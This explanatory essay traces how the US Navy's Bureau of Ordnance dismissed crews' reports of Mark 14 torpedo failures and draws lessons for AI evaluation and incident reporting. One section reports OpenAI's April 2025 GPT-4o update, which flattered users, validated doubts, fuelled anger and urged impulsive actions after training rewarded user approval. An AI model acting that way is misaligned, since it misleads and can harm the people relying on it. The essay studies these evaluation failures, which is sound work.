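# How the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed reports of torpedo failure, and the lessons for AI incident reporting

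## The Mark 14 torpedo, the Bureau of Ordnance and how crews reported failures

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the torpedo had three serious defects that nobody yet understood. It ran about ten feet deeper than it was set to run, it often exploded before reaching the target, and it often failed to explode when it hit a hull. The Bureau of Ordnance was the US Navy office that designed, bought and tested naval weapons. For much of the next two years, its officers preferred to blame the submarine crews who reported the failures, and the Navy did not have all three defects under control until the autumn of 1943. Companies that train AI models now also receive failure reports from outsiders and have to decide which to believe.

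### The weapon and its exploder

The Mark 14 was 21 inches across and about 20 feet long, and weighed roughly a ton and a half. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* likens it to a small robot submarine. Compressed air pushed it out of the tube. An alcohol flame then turned a spray of water into steam, which drove a turbine, and a gyroscope kept the torpedo on course. The *Torpedoes* chapter of the Bureau's official history, on ibiblio, gives two speed settings, 46 knots with a range of 4,500 yards and 31.5 knots with a range of 9,000. Captains seldom used the slower setting early in the war.

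The crew also set a running depth. A hydrostat, which responds to water pressure, worked with a pendulum to move the torpedo's horizontal rudders until the pressure matched the chosen depth. Each torpedo came with a log of its trial runs, which the submarine's torpedo officer relied on to work out his settings. The warhead at first held 507 pounds of TNT. The Bureau enlarged it in steps to 668 pounds of Torpex, an explosive about 50 percent more powerful than TNT.

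The Mark 6 exploder, a 91-pound mechanism, set off the warhead. In its contact exploder, the impact against a hull dislodged a metal ring, which released a spring-driven firing pin. The pin struck a cap, the cap fired a small charge, and that charge fired the main one. The magnetic exploder could work without impact because a steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed through the distortion, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil. Vacuum tubes amplified the signal, which moved a lever that dislodged the same ring. To protect the submarine, neither part could fire until the torpedo had run about 450 yards. Submariners used "premature" for an explosion too far from the target to damage it and "dud" for a torpedo that hit without exploding.

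The Bureau wanted the magnetic exploder because it could set off a torpedo beneath a battleship instead of against its protected sides. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, describes the "blisters" along those sides, outer compartments full of water or fuel oil that took the force of a hit and left the main hull intact. The bottom had no such protection. Water also confines an explosion in every direction except upward, so a charge that goes off beneath the keel sends most of its force into the ship and can break its back. The official history on ibiblio adds that the exploder in effect enlarged the target, because the torpedo did not have to touch the ship.

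Work on the magnetic exploder began in June 1922, and the Bureau kept it so secret that for years it supplied the fleet with a look-alike that had no magnetic part. It did not begin a limited issue of the real exploder until the summer of 1941, and crews went to war barely familiar with it. The requirement had also changed by then, because the Mark 14's main targets turned out to be Japanese merchant ships rather than armoured battleships. Matthews counts the failure to react to this change among the lessons of the case.

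The depth setting depended on the exploder. For a contact hit, the torpedo had to run shallow enough to strike the hull, while for a magnetic shot it had to pass underneath. Early in 1942 the Bureau suggested setting magnetic shots to run ten feet below the keel. Either kind of attack could fail if the torpedo ran ten feet deeper than set.

### Who made it and who used it

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested torpedoes for the Bureau. According to Milford's *Torpedoes Through the Thirties*, no other Navy establishment or private firm designed or made a torpedo for the Navy, or even a part of one, from July 1923 until 1940. The people who judged whether the Mark 14 worked were therefore colleagues of its designers, and there was no second laboratory to check their work.

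The Bureau supervised Newport from Washington and sent the fleet instructions for using the torpedo. Matthews considers it probably the most powerful of the Navy's technical offices, and it drew the highest-ranked graduates of the Naval Academy. Its nickname was "the Gun Club" because its main interest was battleship guns.

Edward Beach, who served aboard the submarine *Trigger*, recalls in American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence* that the Navy began the war with three autonomous submarine forces, based in the Atlantic, at Pearl Harbor and at Manila. The Manila force withdrew as Japan took the Philippines, and its successor, the Southwest Pacific command, operated from Fremantle, Australia. Each force commander read his own captains' reports, so evidence about the same torpedo was scattered across separate commands.

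Six admirals recur in the story:

- William Blandy was Chief of the Bureau from early 1941 until late 1943.
- Robert English commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor from May 1942 until he died in an air crash in January 1943.
- Charles Lockwood, a submariner since 1914, took over the Southwest Pacific submarines in May 1942, as Defense Media Network relates, and succeeded English at Pearl Harbor early in 1943.
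- Ralph Christie had led the development of the magnetic exploder as a young officer at Newport, and commanded the Fremantle submarines from early 1943.
- Chester Nimitz was Commander in Chief of the Pacific Fleet, and so the superior of English and later of Lockwood at Pearl Harbor.
- Ernest King, in Washington, commanded the whole United States Fleet and from March 1942 was also Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer.

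### A shortage of torpedoes

A Mark 14 cost about $10,000. In the sequel to his article, for the Naval Submarine League, Milford compares that with the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine. Newport built torpedoes slowly and largely by hand. In January 1938 its backlog was so large that planners expected to be 2,425 torpedoes short by July 1942, even without a war. When President Roosevelt proclaimed a national emergency in September 1939, output was three a day. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy had come to need about 50 torpedoes a day of all types, but Newport and the reopened station at Alexandria, Virginia, could together make about 23.

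The war immediately widened the gap. On 10 December 1941 a Japanese air raid on the Cavite Navy Yard, near Manila, destroyed 233 Mark 14s. The Navy's factories built only about 2,000 submarine torpedoes in 1942. Some submarines went on patrol with the older Mark 10, or with destroyer torpedoes in their after tubes.

Officers opposed testing because torpedoes were scarce. Beach remembers them dismissing proposals to fire torpedoes with full-weight warheads through nets, a simple way to measure how deep they actually ran, as a waste of precious weapons. The argument looks weak, since the net trial that Lockwood ordered in June 1942 needed only three shots. By that month, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production, with very little success.

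### From the patrol report to Washington

Captains complained mainly through the patrol reports they wrote at the end of each cruise. John Clear, a retired submariner who helped to digitise more than 1,600 of these reports, lists the headings that the Pacific submarine command prescribed. They included the narrative, the weather, "Attacks", "Major defects", the crew's health and final remarks. Clear noticed that the prose was so flat that the sinking of a battleship read like routine business. These were field reports, meaning accounts of failure from people using a product under real conditions rather than from its maker's tests.

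The report went first to the captain's superiors, who added endorsements, official judgements on the patrol that included how much damage to credit to the boat. In October 1942 the officers of *Trigger* believed that they had sunk a tanker, but their superiors credited them only with "damage". Beach later concluded that the tanker had probably escaped unhurt, so the endorsers had good reason to be strict. But this put a captain in an awkward position, because he complained about his torpedoes in the same report his superiors used to judge his performance.

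From there a complaint could go to the Bureau, which analysed combat reports as they arrived, and force commanders also wrote to Blandy directly. The first complaints about depth took this route. On 24 December 1941 Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the *Sargo*, fired twelve torpedoes at four ships and hit nothing, although his last four shots were textbook attacks. After another miss some days later, he broke radio silence to question the weapon. Other captains had similar experiences, and their suspicions reached the Bureau. Cox writes that the Bureau at first blamed the captains. But Blandy ordered Newport to test again in February and March 1942, and the tests showed the torpedo running four feet too deep. He wrote to Thomas Withers, English's predecessor at Pearl Harbor, on 30 March, and the Bureau notified the submarine forces generally on 29 April.

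The crews received a formal answer about four months after the *Sargo*'s attacks, but it put the error at four feet, less than half the true figure. Newport had seen signs of a four-foot error in October 1941, before the war, though Milford notes that the submarine commands did not hear of it then.

People at different points on this route had different powers. A captain could choose his depth setting, but he needed permission to disconnect the magnetic exploder. By Cox's account, nearly all the captains who came to suspect the exploder asked for that permission, and their superiors refused. Jacobs disconnected his anyway on that first patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. A force commander could forward a complaint or run his own trial. Nimitz could ban the magnetic exploder throughout his fleet. The Bureau and Newport were responsible for redesign, although workshops at Pearl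 Harbor modified the contact exploder in 1943 without waiting for them. Of these officers, only King had both authority over the fleet and enough influence in Washington to make the Bureau look again at the torpedo, which he did in the summer of 1942.

Some of what crews knew never entered their reports. The more successful captains learned to set their torpedoes much shallower than ordered. Beach writes that they shared the trick over drinks between patrols and left it out of their reports because open disobedience would have brought censure. Cox describes captains who secretly disconnected the magnetic exploder, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. An analyst in Washington who believed these reports would have credited the Bureau's settings and exploder with results they had not produced.

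### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 1941 | *Sargo* fires twelve torpedoes without a hit; the first complaints follow |
| 30 March 1942 | Blandy acknowledges a depth error of four feet |
| 20 June 1942 | Lockwood begins net trials in Australia, which point to an error of about eleven feet |
| 1 August 1942 | The Bureau informs the fleet of a ten-foot error |
| 24 June 1943 | Nimitz orders the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic exploder |
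| 24 July 1943 | *Tinosa* hits a large tanker with one dud after another |
| Autumn 1943 | The Navy corrects the contact exploder |

Accounts differ on two of these dates. The official history on ibiblio puts Nimitz's order on 24 July 1943, the same day as the *Tinosa*'s attack. Cox, Milford and the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* all give 24 June, so the official history seems most likely to have the month wrong. *Damn the torpedoes*, a Montana State University dissertation that draws on the patrol reports, dates the end of the affair to October 1943, while Matthews prefers late summer. Christie's submarines in Australia kept the magnetic exploder for some months after Nimitz's order.

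### The same roles in AI

In AI, the developer is the organisation that trains a model and can change it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the position that the Bureau and Newport held together. A deployed system is the model in the form people use, whether in a chatbot, a coding tool or another company's product. Its users correspond to the submarine crews. A red-teamer deliberately probes an AI system for harmful or unintended behaviour and reports what they find. Lockwood came closest to that role when he had torpedoes fired into a net to look for the fault.

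*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common AI reporting form, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible for a system to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The Mark 14 left the factory with a flaw, its tendency to run deep, but submarine crews mostly learned of the torpedo's flaws through incidents such as the *Sargo*'s failed attacks. A flaw report describes the condition whether or not harm has occurred, so a red-teamer can send one before anyone is harmed.

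Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and credibility, and deciding who handles each. Escalation means passing a report to someone with the authority to order a test, a correction or a withdrawal. Lockwood's request to Nimitz to switch off the magnetic exploder was an escalation.

The parallel has limits. Crews and the Bureau belonged to the same Navy and both answered to King, whereas most users of an AI system share no superior with its developer. Submarines produced some 1,600 patrol reports in the entire war, while Longpre and colleagues count the users of general-purpose AI in the billions, so a developer could not investigate every complaint. The comparison is meant to help decide how, when people outside report a fault that a developer's own tests do not show, their report should reach someone who can order a proper test, and who that person should be.

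## Tests that contain the same error as the thing tested

A shared error is a fault in both a product and the test that checks it, so the test does not reveal it. If a carpenter measures and cuts a shelf using a misprinted tape measure, then checks it with the same tape, the length will appear correct however many times he checks.

Testing can also fail in two more familiar ways. Too few tests can miss an intermittent fault, which more tests of the same kind would probably find. Unrealistic tests can miss a fault that appears only in conditions the testers did not reproduce, and copying those conditions more closely could reveal it. Neither remedy works when the test contains the same error as the product. Even a perfectly realistic trial gives the wrong answer if the testers measure the result with an instrument that has the product's fault. They need a measurement that the fault cannot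 affect.

Newport's depth checks on the Mark 14 had all three weaknesses. Newport tested the torpedo extensively, but the trial logs did not show that it ran about ten feet too deep.

### How the depth control went wrong

The hydrostat in a torpedo's depth control measured depth only by water pressure, which rises steadily with depth in still water. In older American torpedoes, the pendulum dominated the mechanism and limited climbs and dives to one degree, so a torpedo could cover most of its range before it recovered from its first plunge. In the Mark 14's newer mechanism, the Uhlan gear, the hydrostat dominated, and the torpedo reached its set depth almost at once. According to the official history on ibiblio, the designers also moved the mechanism from well forward in the torpedo to the tail, which was closer to the rudders and had more room.

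The move put the pressure port, the opening through which the hydrostat sensed water pressure, on the tapering part of the tail. Water presses unevenly on a moving body. At the tip of the nose the water comes to a stop, and the pressure is far higher than depth alone would produce. Milford's article for the Naval Submarine League puts the excess at the equivalent of 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Farther back the water speeds up as it passes around the body, and the pressure drops. Levy's *Pressure Distribution Measurements on the MK 14-1 and MK 15-1 Torpedoes*, a wartime study using models two inches across, found that the pressure was below the still-water value along about 83 percent of the Mark 14's length.

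Suppose a crew set the torpedo to run at ten feet. When it reached ten feet, the flow past the tail lowered the pressure at the port, and the hydrostat responded as if the torpedo were too shallow. The rudders took it down. At about twenty feet, the extra depth made up for the lost pressure, so the pressure at the port matched that of still water at ten feet and the torpedo levelled off.

A short formula gives the size of the effect:

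measured pressure = ρgd + Cp · ½ρv²

Here ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the true depth and v the torpedo's speed. The first term is the pressure of still water at that depth, and the second is the effect of the flow. The pressure coefficient Cp depends on the port's position. It is 1 at the tip of the nose, zero where the flow leaves the pressure unchanged, and negative where the flow lowers it. Levy's measurements fit this form, since the difference from still-water pressure did not depend on depth and was proportional to ½ρv².

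The depth control steers until the measured pressure equals ρg times the set depth. Rearranging gives the error:

true depth − set depth = −Cp · v²/2g

At 46 knots, v²/2g is about 94 feet, so a Cp of only about −0.11 makes the torpedo run ten feet too deep. At the slower setting of 31.5 knots, v²/2g is about 44 feet, and the same coefficient gives an error of just under five feet. Captains mostly fired at the faster setting, where the error was larger.

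These figures are an illustration, calculated as if the flow accounted for all ten feet and the heavier warhead for none. If the warhead accounted for four feet, a Cp of about −0.06 would explain the other six.

### Why Newport's recorder showed the set depth

Newport measured the depth of its trial runs with a depth and roll recorder fitted inside the exercise head. Vose (2004), a naval officer who had lived at Newport as a teenager when his father was production officer there, describes the recorder from memory in *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes*. Water pressure moved one marker over a clockwork-driven paper tape, and a pendulum moved a second marker when the torpedo rolled. Each recorder had its own calibrated scale, and the staff tested it before and after a run. Vose has no doubt that the recorders were accurate. The fault was in their position just behind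 the curved nose, where the flow also lowers the pressure.

By Milford's account, the pressure at the recorder was too low by almost the same amount as at the port in the tail. So when a torpedo set for ten feet ran at twenty, the recorder marked about ten feet, and the log showed a good run. The staff's checks on the recorder could not reveal the error. They lowered it to a known depth or put it in a pressurised tank, where it read correctly because no water was flowing past it. These checks probably made Newport trust the recorder more.

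The recorder and the depth control both worked out depth from the pressure on the skin of the fast-moving torpedo, so the flow affected both in the same direction. The recorder seemed to be an independent check because it sat at the other end of the torpedo and, as Vose remembers, came from a well-known English firm. But two instruments are independent only if the same cause is unlikely to push both readings wrong, and separate makers do not guarantee that.

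Milford notes that the theory needed to understand the problem was readily available in the 1930s, though most design engineers probably did not know it. The government's wartime research committee did not ask for pressure measurements on the Mark 13, the Navy's aircraft torpedo, until October 1943. Levy writes in *Pressure Distribution on the MK-13 Series Torpedoes with Shroud Ring Tails* that their main purpose was to find out whether true still-water pressure operated the depth control.

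The Navy corrected the Mark 14 by moving the port to a free-flooding space in the middle of the torpedo, where the pressure is close to that of still water. The Bureau distributed conversion kits late in 1942, and Milford dates the change in service from the second half of 1943. Levy recommended leaving the recorder's intake where it was and, if necessary, correcting the readings by calculation, because pressure changes so quickly along the nose that a small mistake in placing a new intake would have caused a large error. A biased instrument can still be useful if someone has measured its bias by other means.

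### Light exercise heads and shots set to miss

The weight of the warhead also contributed to the problem. A torpedo with a warhead was heavier than the water it displaced, so it sank at the end of its run. For trials, Newport replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end so that it would float. For years the exercise head closely matched the warhead. Then the Bureau began to enlarge the explosive charge, so crews were firing torpedoes with heavier noses than the ones Newport had tested, and the extra weight made them run deeper.

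Firing torpedoes with full-weight dummy warheads would have corrected this unrealistic test. According to the official history on ibiblio, testers did this occasionally, but too seldom to expose the difference. Newport also fired its trial shots from a barge, whereas submarines launched from submerged tubes. Milford lists this difference in launching among the possible causes of depth errors in torpedoes generally.

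The light exercise heads help explain why the Bureau at first admitted an error of only four feet. Milford infers from Blandy's letters to Withers that the Bureau and Newport blamed the four feet on test heads that were lighter than warheads. This explanation was correct but incomplete. When extra weight makes a torpedo run deeper, the pressure at the recorder rises, so the recorder can show that part of the error, but it cannot show the part caused by the flow. A more realistic trial with the same recorder would probably have found a few feet of error and missed the rest.

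The older Mark 10 also ran deeper than set, by four feet, mostly because of the change from exercise heads to warheads. The Bureau discovered this only after the torpedo had been in service for more than 25 years. In January 1942 it told crews about the error, and they compensated by setting the torpedo shallower. The same four-foot correction would have left a Mark 14 running about six feet too deep.

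Fleet exercises did not show how deep the torpedoes actually ran. Crews always set practice shots to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it or the torpedo, and a torpedo that passed twenty feet below a hull looked much like one that passed ten feet below. The Bureau relied on Newport to check the true depth, which Newport did using the recorder. Evidence that contradicted the recorder came mostly by accident, as in 1938, when a destroyer command recovered torpedoes with mud on their heads.

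In 1943 Blandy sent Newport a severe directive that the Navy adopt no torpedo device as standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. This rule dealt with the problem of light exercise heads. It would not by itself have dealt with the recorder's error, because even on a full-weight torpedo fired from a submarine, the recorder would still have logged a shallower depth than the torpedo actually ran.

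### The net tests that Newport discounted

Newport could measure depth without using pressure by firing a torpedo through a net and measuring how far down the hole was. Until the proving range acquired sonic instruments, this was the only way to check how a recorder behaved in a running torpedo. Newport occasionally fired through nets, but it discounted the results when they contradicted the recorder.

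It had reasons to object to net tests, which were laborious and expensive. Even a slight current stopped a net from hanging straight, and the distance from the top of the net to a given strand changed once the net was in the water. The objection about currents was right about the direction of the error, because a slanting net hangs shallower than its length suggests, so a hole in it makes a torpedo seem to have run deeper than it did.

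The size of the discrepancy should have counted against that explanation. A torpedo running at ten feet would pierce a straight net at the twenty-foot mark only if the net leaned 60 degrees from the vertical. Observers would have noticed a current strong enough to tilt the net that far, and could have repeated the shot at slack tide.

The recorder's readings could all contain the same error and still be repeatable. The net's readings were rougher, which probably made the recorder seem the better instrument, but they were accurate enough to detect an error of ten feet. The disagreement showed that at least one method was wrong, and only the net measured depth without relying on pressure. Lockwood's officers also used a net when they finally measured the error in 1942. Milford describes the mechanism with some sympathy for the engineers, but he finds no excuse for their failure to check the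 recorder against an absolute standard.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An AI developer can make a similar mistake by training a model to score well on one measure and then judging it by much the same measure. In one documented case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" for a pattern in which a model pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better ones.

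OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

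OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

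Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares results | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
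| Expert testers | Hands-on use and judgement | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flattered or agreed too readily | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, and a bad result could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking to do direct harm. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures.

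The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

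### How far user approval was a shared error

A thumbs-up depends partly on how good an answer is and partly on how pleasant it is to read, and training on thumbs-ups rewards both. An A/B test that counts thumbs-ups, preferences and return visits also rewards both, so a model that has become more flattering can look more useful. The depth control had steered the torpedo until a distorted pressure reading matched the setting. Similarly, training pushed GPT-4o towards answers that users approved of, and the A/B test then measured their approval.

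To that extent user approval was a shared error, and it affected the check that decided the release. Its contribution to the model's behaviour is less certain. OpenAI describes the feedback signal as "likely amplifying" the shift, alongside other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but doesn't estimate how much any of them contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH afterwards concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

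The offline evaluations failed for a different reason. OpenAI says they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so the problem was too few tests. The gap was avoidable, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. One way to test for sycophancy is to ask questions with known answers, have a simulated user insist on a wrong one, and count how often the model gives in. This scores the model against the facts rather than by whether users enjoyed the conversation.

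Users were also better able to detect the error than Newport's recorder, which could not have revealed the effect of the flow over any number of runs. ChatGPT users began to complain as soon as the update reached them. They were judging the model's overall manner, often in public, while a thumbs-up usually concerns a single answer. OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, and many others may have gone on liking the flattery, so a longer A/B test might have reached the same result.

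An A/B test can also miss a fault that the old and new versions share, because it compares one with the other. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version was the March update, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates, including March's, were too sycophantic.

Like the nets at Newport, the expert testers provided a separate check. Their method was rough and subjective, but it did not depend on how many users pressed a button. OpenAI has since committed to letting such judgements block a release even when A/B results look good, and to adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. How independent those evaluations are will depend on who or what grades the answers.

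### When one model grades another

Developers often use another language model for the grading, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge, because it is cheaper and faster than asking people. The judge may have learned from the same kind of human preferences as the model it grades. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how developers train specialised judges to predict human preferences, and how researchers commonly assess judges by how well their verdicts match human preferences. If the people supplying those preferences favour agreeable answers, the judge can learn the same bias and still score well.

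Judges can also share factual mistakes with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, their answers matched 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

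The researchers then used some of the models as judges in place of the answer key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the judge and the model it is grading both get ten questions wrong, the judge would pass about six of those answers at the first leaderboard's average rate. It would pass about three if their errors were unrelated. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

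Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Developers have since replaced many of the models in the study, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems or to longer answers. But the overlap in errors grew with accuracy, so there is little reason to expect better models to remove it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour familiar answers and related models, and warns against treating a judge's agreement with the model it grades as independent verification.

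Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers already known to be correct. This is the same remedy as Levy's correction for the recorder, since a limited set of independent measurements shows how far off the recorder or the judge is. It is harder to apply to flattery, which has no answer key, so people have to label the examples. If they are asked only which answer they prefer, their labels may favour the flattering one. They need to answer a narrower question, such as whether the model dropped a correct claim because the user objected.

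## Defects that hide other defects

From August 1942, crews knew how deep the Mark 14 really ran and set it shallower to compensate. More torpedoes then reached their targets, which exposed two further defects that had been there from the start, first one in the magnetic exploder and then one in the contact exploder.

One defect masks another when people can't see the second until they have corrected the first. If a car has a dead battery and a blocked fuel line, a mechanic may not discover the blocked line until he has replaced the battery. The car still won't start with the new battery, so the owner may wrongly conclude that there was nothing wrong with the old one.

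For an attack to succeed, a torpedo had to run at the right depth, get close to the ship without exploding, and then explode. If it failed at one step, the crew usually learned nothing about the next.

### The order in which the defects appeared

| Period | What crews saw | What they inferred | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the depth correction (December 1941 to July 1942) | Well-aimed torpedoes passed the target without exploding | Many captains suspected deep running, and some also suspected the magnetic exploder | The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, often too far below the hull for either exploder to work |
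| After the depth correction (August 1942 to June 1943) | More hits, but also explosions short of the target and some duds | Many captains blamed the magnetic exploder | The magnetic exploder often fired too early, and the contact exploder was defective as well |
| After Nimitz ordered the magnetic exploder switched off (from late June 1943) | Prematures stopped, but torpedoes struck hulls without exploding | The contact exploder was defective | A square hit at high speed could jam the firing pin |

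The Bureau's historians, in the official history on ibiblio, complain of "the diabolical way in which each defect concealed another". But the concealment was only partial, since crews reported duds almost from the beginning of the war. One early suspected cause was the anticountermining device, a safety mechanism meant to stop a nearby explosion from setting off the warhead. It could also stop the exploder from working properly. Disabling it helped somewhat, which may have made the remaining duds easier to overlook.

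The magnetic exploder also helped hide the depth error. When a torpedo set for a contact hit ran too deep and passed under the hull, the magnetic exploder sometimes detonated it there and damaged the ship. The captain who fired it saw an explosion at the target and had no reason to question the depth. Officers had made a similar mistake before the war, when they assumed that a few feet of extra depth did not matter because the magnetic exploder would detonate the torpedo beneath the ship.

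### Why the magnetic exploder fired at the wrong time

The voltage in the magnetic exploder's coil depended on how quickly the horizontal part of the magnetic field changed as the torpedo moved:

voltage ∝ v · dB/dx

Here v is the torpedo's speed, B the horizontal part of the field, and x the distance along the torpedo's path. The exploder therefore reacted to a steep change in the field, wherever that change occurred. It worked as intended only if the steepest change lay under the keel.

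The magnetic exploder's performance depended on magnetic latitude, the distance from the magnetic equator. At Newport the earth's field points steeply downward, and a steel ship disturbs the horizontal part of the field most sharply almost directly beneath itself. Near the magnetic equator, where the field is nearly horizontal, the disturbance changes more gradually, and its steepest part can be well away from the keel. An exploder adjusted for northern waters could fire too early in the South Pacific, or not fire at all.

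The Bureau eventually gave captains a formula to deal with this. It used the magnetic latitude, the torpedo's depth setting, and the target's course, width, draught and any treatment to reduce its magnetism. A captain looking through a periscope could only estimate several of these, and even with the formula, the fleet did not go back to using the exploder.

The exploder could also arm before the torpedo had steadied. A small turbine, turned by the water, armed it over the first 450 yards, or about 17 seconds at 46 knots, while the torpedo was supposed to settle on its course and depth. If the torpedo was still rolling or pitching when the exploder armed, the coil's movement within the earth's magnetic field could produce a voltage with no ship nearby. The Bureau concluded from experiments that the short arming distance made premature explosions more likely, and it proposed 700 yards, or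 about 27 seconds. The Pacific commands rejected the proposal. Crews already complained that 450 yards was too long, since a torpedo could not sink a ship closer than that.

Premature explosions had many possible causes, so crews could still report them after one cause was corrected. Water could leak into the exploder's cavity in torpedoes that were ready to fire. The electrical generator was another weak point. The Bureau at first blamed most premature explosions on badly adjusted brushes, the contacts that carry current from the generator's moving part, and on warping of the discs that held them. Before the end of 1942, it told Newport to redesign the exploder to run on batteries.

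The depth correction made these prematures more noticeable. A torpedo running far below a ship met only a weak part of the ship's magnetic field. Once crews set their torpedoes shallower, the torpedoes entered the stronger field before they reached the hull, and an imperfectly adjusted exploder could fire as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope, such an explosion could look like a hit, so some captains probably reported prematures as successes.

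### What the prewar tests covered

On 8 May 1926 Newport fired two live torpedoes fitted with the magnetic exploder at the hulk of the submarine L-8. The first ran under the target without exploding, and the second sank it. The official history mentions only the success and calls it the first shot, but the Naval Submarine League's article describes official photographs of both. One success in two shots is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

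Newport did not fire another live warhead with a magnetic exploder before the war. William Pratt, then Chief of Naval Operations, offered the Bureau the hulk of an old destroyer, the *Ericsson*, as a target. But he forbade live warheads and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if a torpedo hit it by mistake, and the Bureau declined.

Christie saw the need to test the exploder in other latitudes, and at his urging the cruiser *Indianapolis* fired 100 trial shots within ten degrees of the equator and collected some 7,000 readings. The torpedoes carried exercise heads with an electric eye that photographed the view above, and the magnetic exploder set off a little guncotton instead of a warhead. The trials tested the magnetic sensing in roughly the right part of the world, but they did not test whether a live torpedo would destroy a ship or whether the contact exploder would work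 when it struck a hull.

In 1939 Newport reported prematures that it could not explain. The Bureau sent a physicist, who worked on the exploder with his assistants for about a week and found four separate causes. He also told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. William Furlong, then the Bureau's chief, ordered corrections, but they did not go far enough. So when captains began to report prematures in 1942, the Bureau already had a warning on file about both the exploder and the tests.

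Secrecy deprived the Bureau of many inexpensive trials. Newport wrote a service manual for the exploder but kept it in a safe instead of printing it. Crews practised with a look-alike exploder, although their routine shots under target ships could have tested the real one. The official history acknowledges that issuing the real exploder earlier would have provided a large number of tests.

### Why a good hit could produce a dud

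In older contact exploders, the firing pin moved forward along the torpedo's length, so a harder collision threw it harder at the cap and made the exploder more reliable. In the Mark 6, a spring drove the pin vertically. When the torpedo struck a hull, the sudden deceleration pressed the block that carried the pin against its guides, and the friction could slow the pin too much to set off the cap. In a severe collision the guides bent, and the pin could miss the cap or jam.

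A simple model shows why speed mattered:

friction = μ · m · a

Here, μ measures how strongly the surfaces resist sliding, m is the mass of the moving block, and a is the torpedo's deceleration. The spring has to overcome this friction and still drive the pin hard enough to fire the cap. If torpedoes stop over about the same distance whatever their speed, the deceleration rises with the square of the speed.

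The same contact mechanism had worked satisfactorily in the Mark 13 aircraft torpedo, which ran at 33.5 knots. At 46 knots, the friction is about 1.9 times as high. When tests in the late 1930s showed too much friction, Newport fitted a stronger spring, which worked at the speeds of the time. Later torpedoes ran faster, and no one at Newport noticed that the extra speed had eliminated the spring's margin.

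The formula also helps explain why glancing hits often worked. When a torpedo hits a hull at 45 degrees, only about 71 percent of its speed is directed into the hull. For a 46-knot torpedo, that is about 33 knots, close to the speed of the Mark 13. The calculation ignores the hull's shape and how the torpedo crumples, but it shows how a torpedo could explode on a glancing hit when it would not on a square one. Captains normally tried for square hits, so their most accurate shots were the most likely to be duds.

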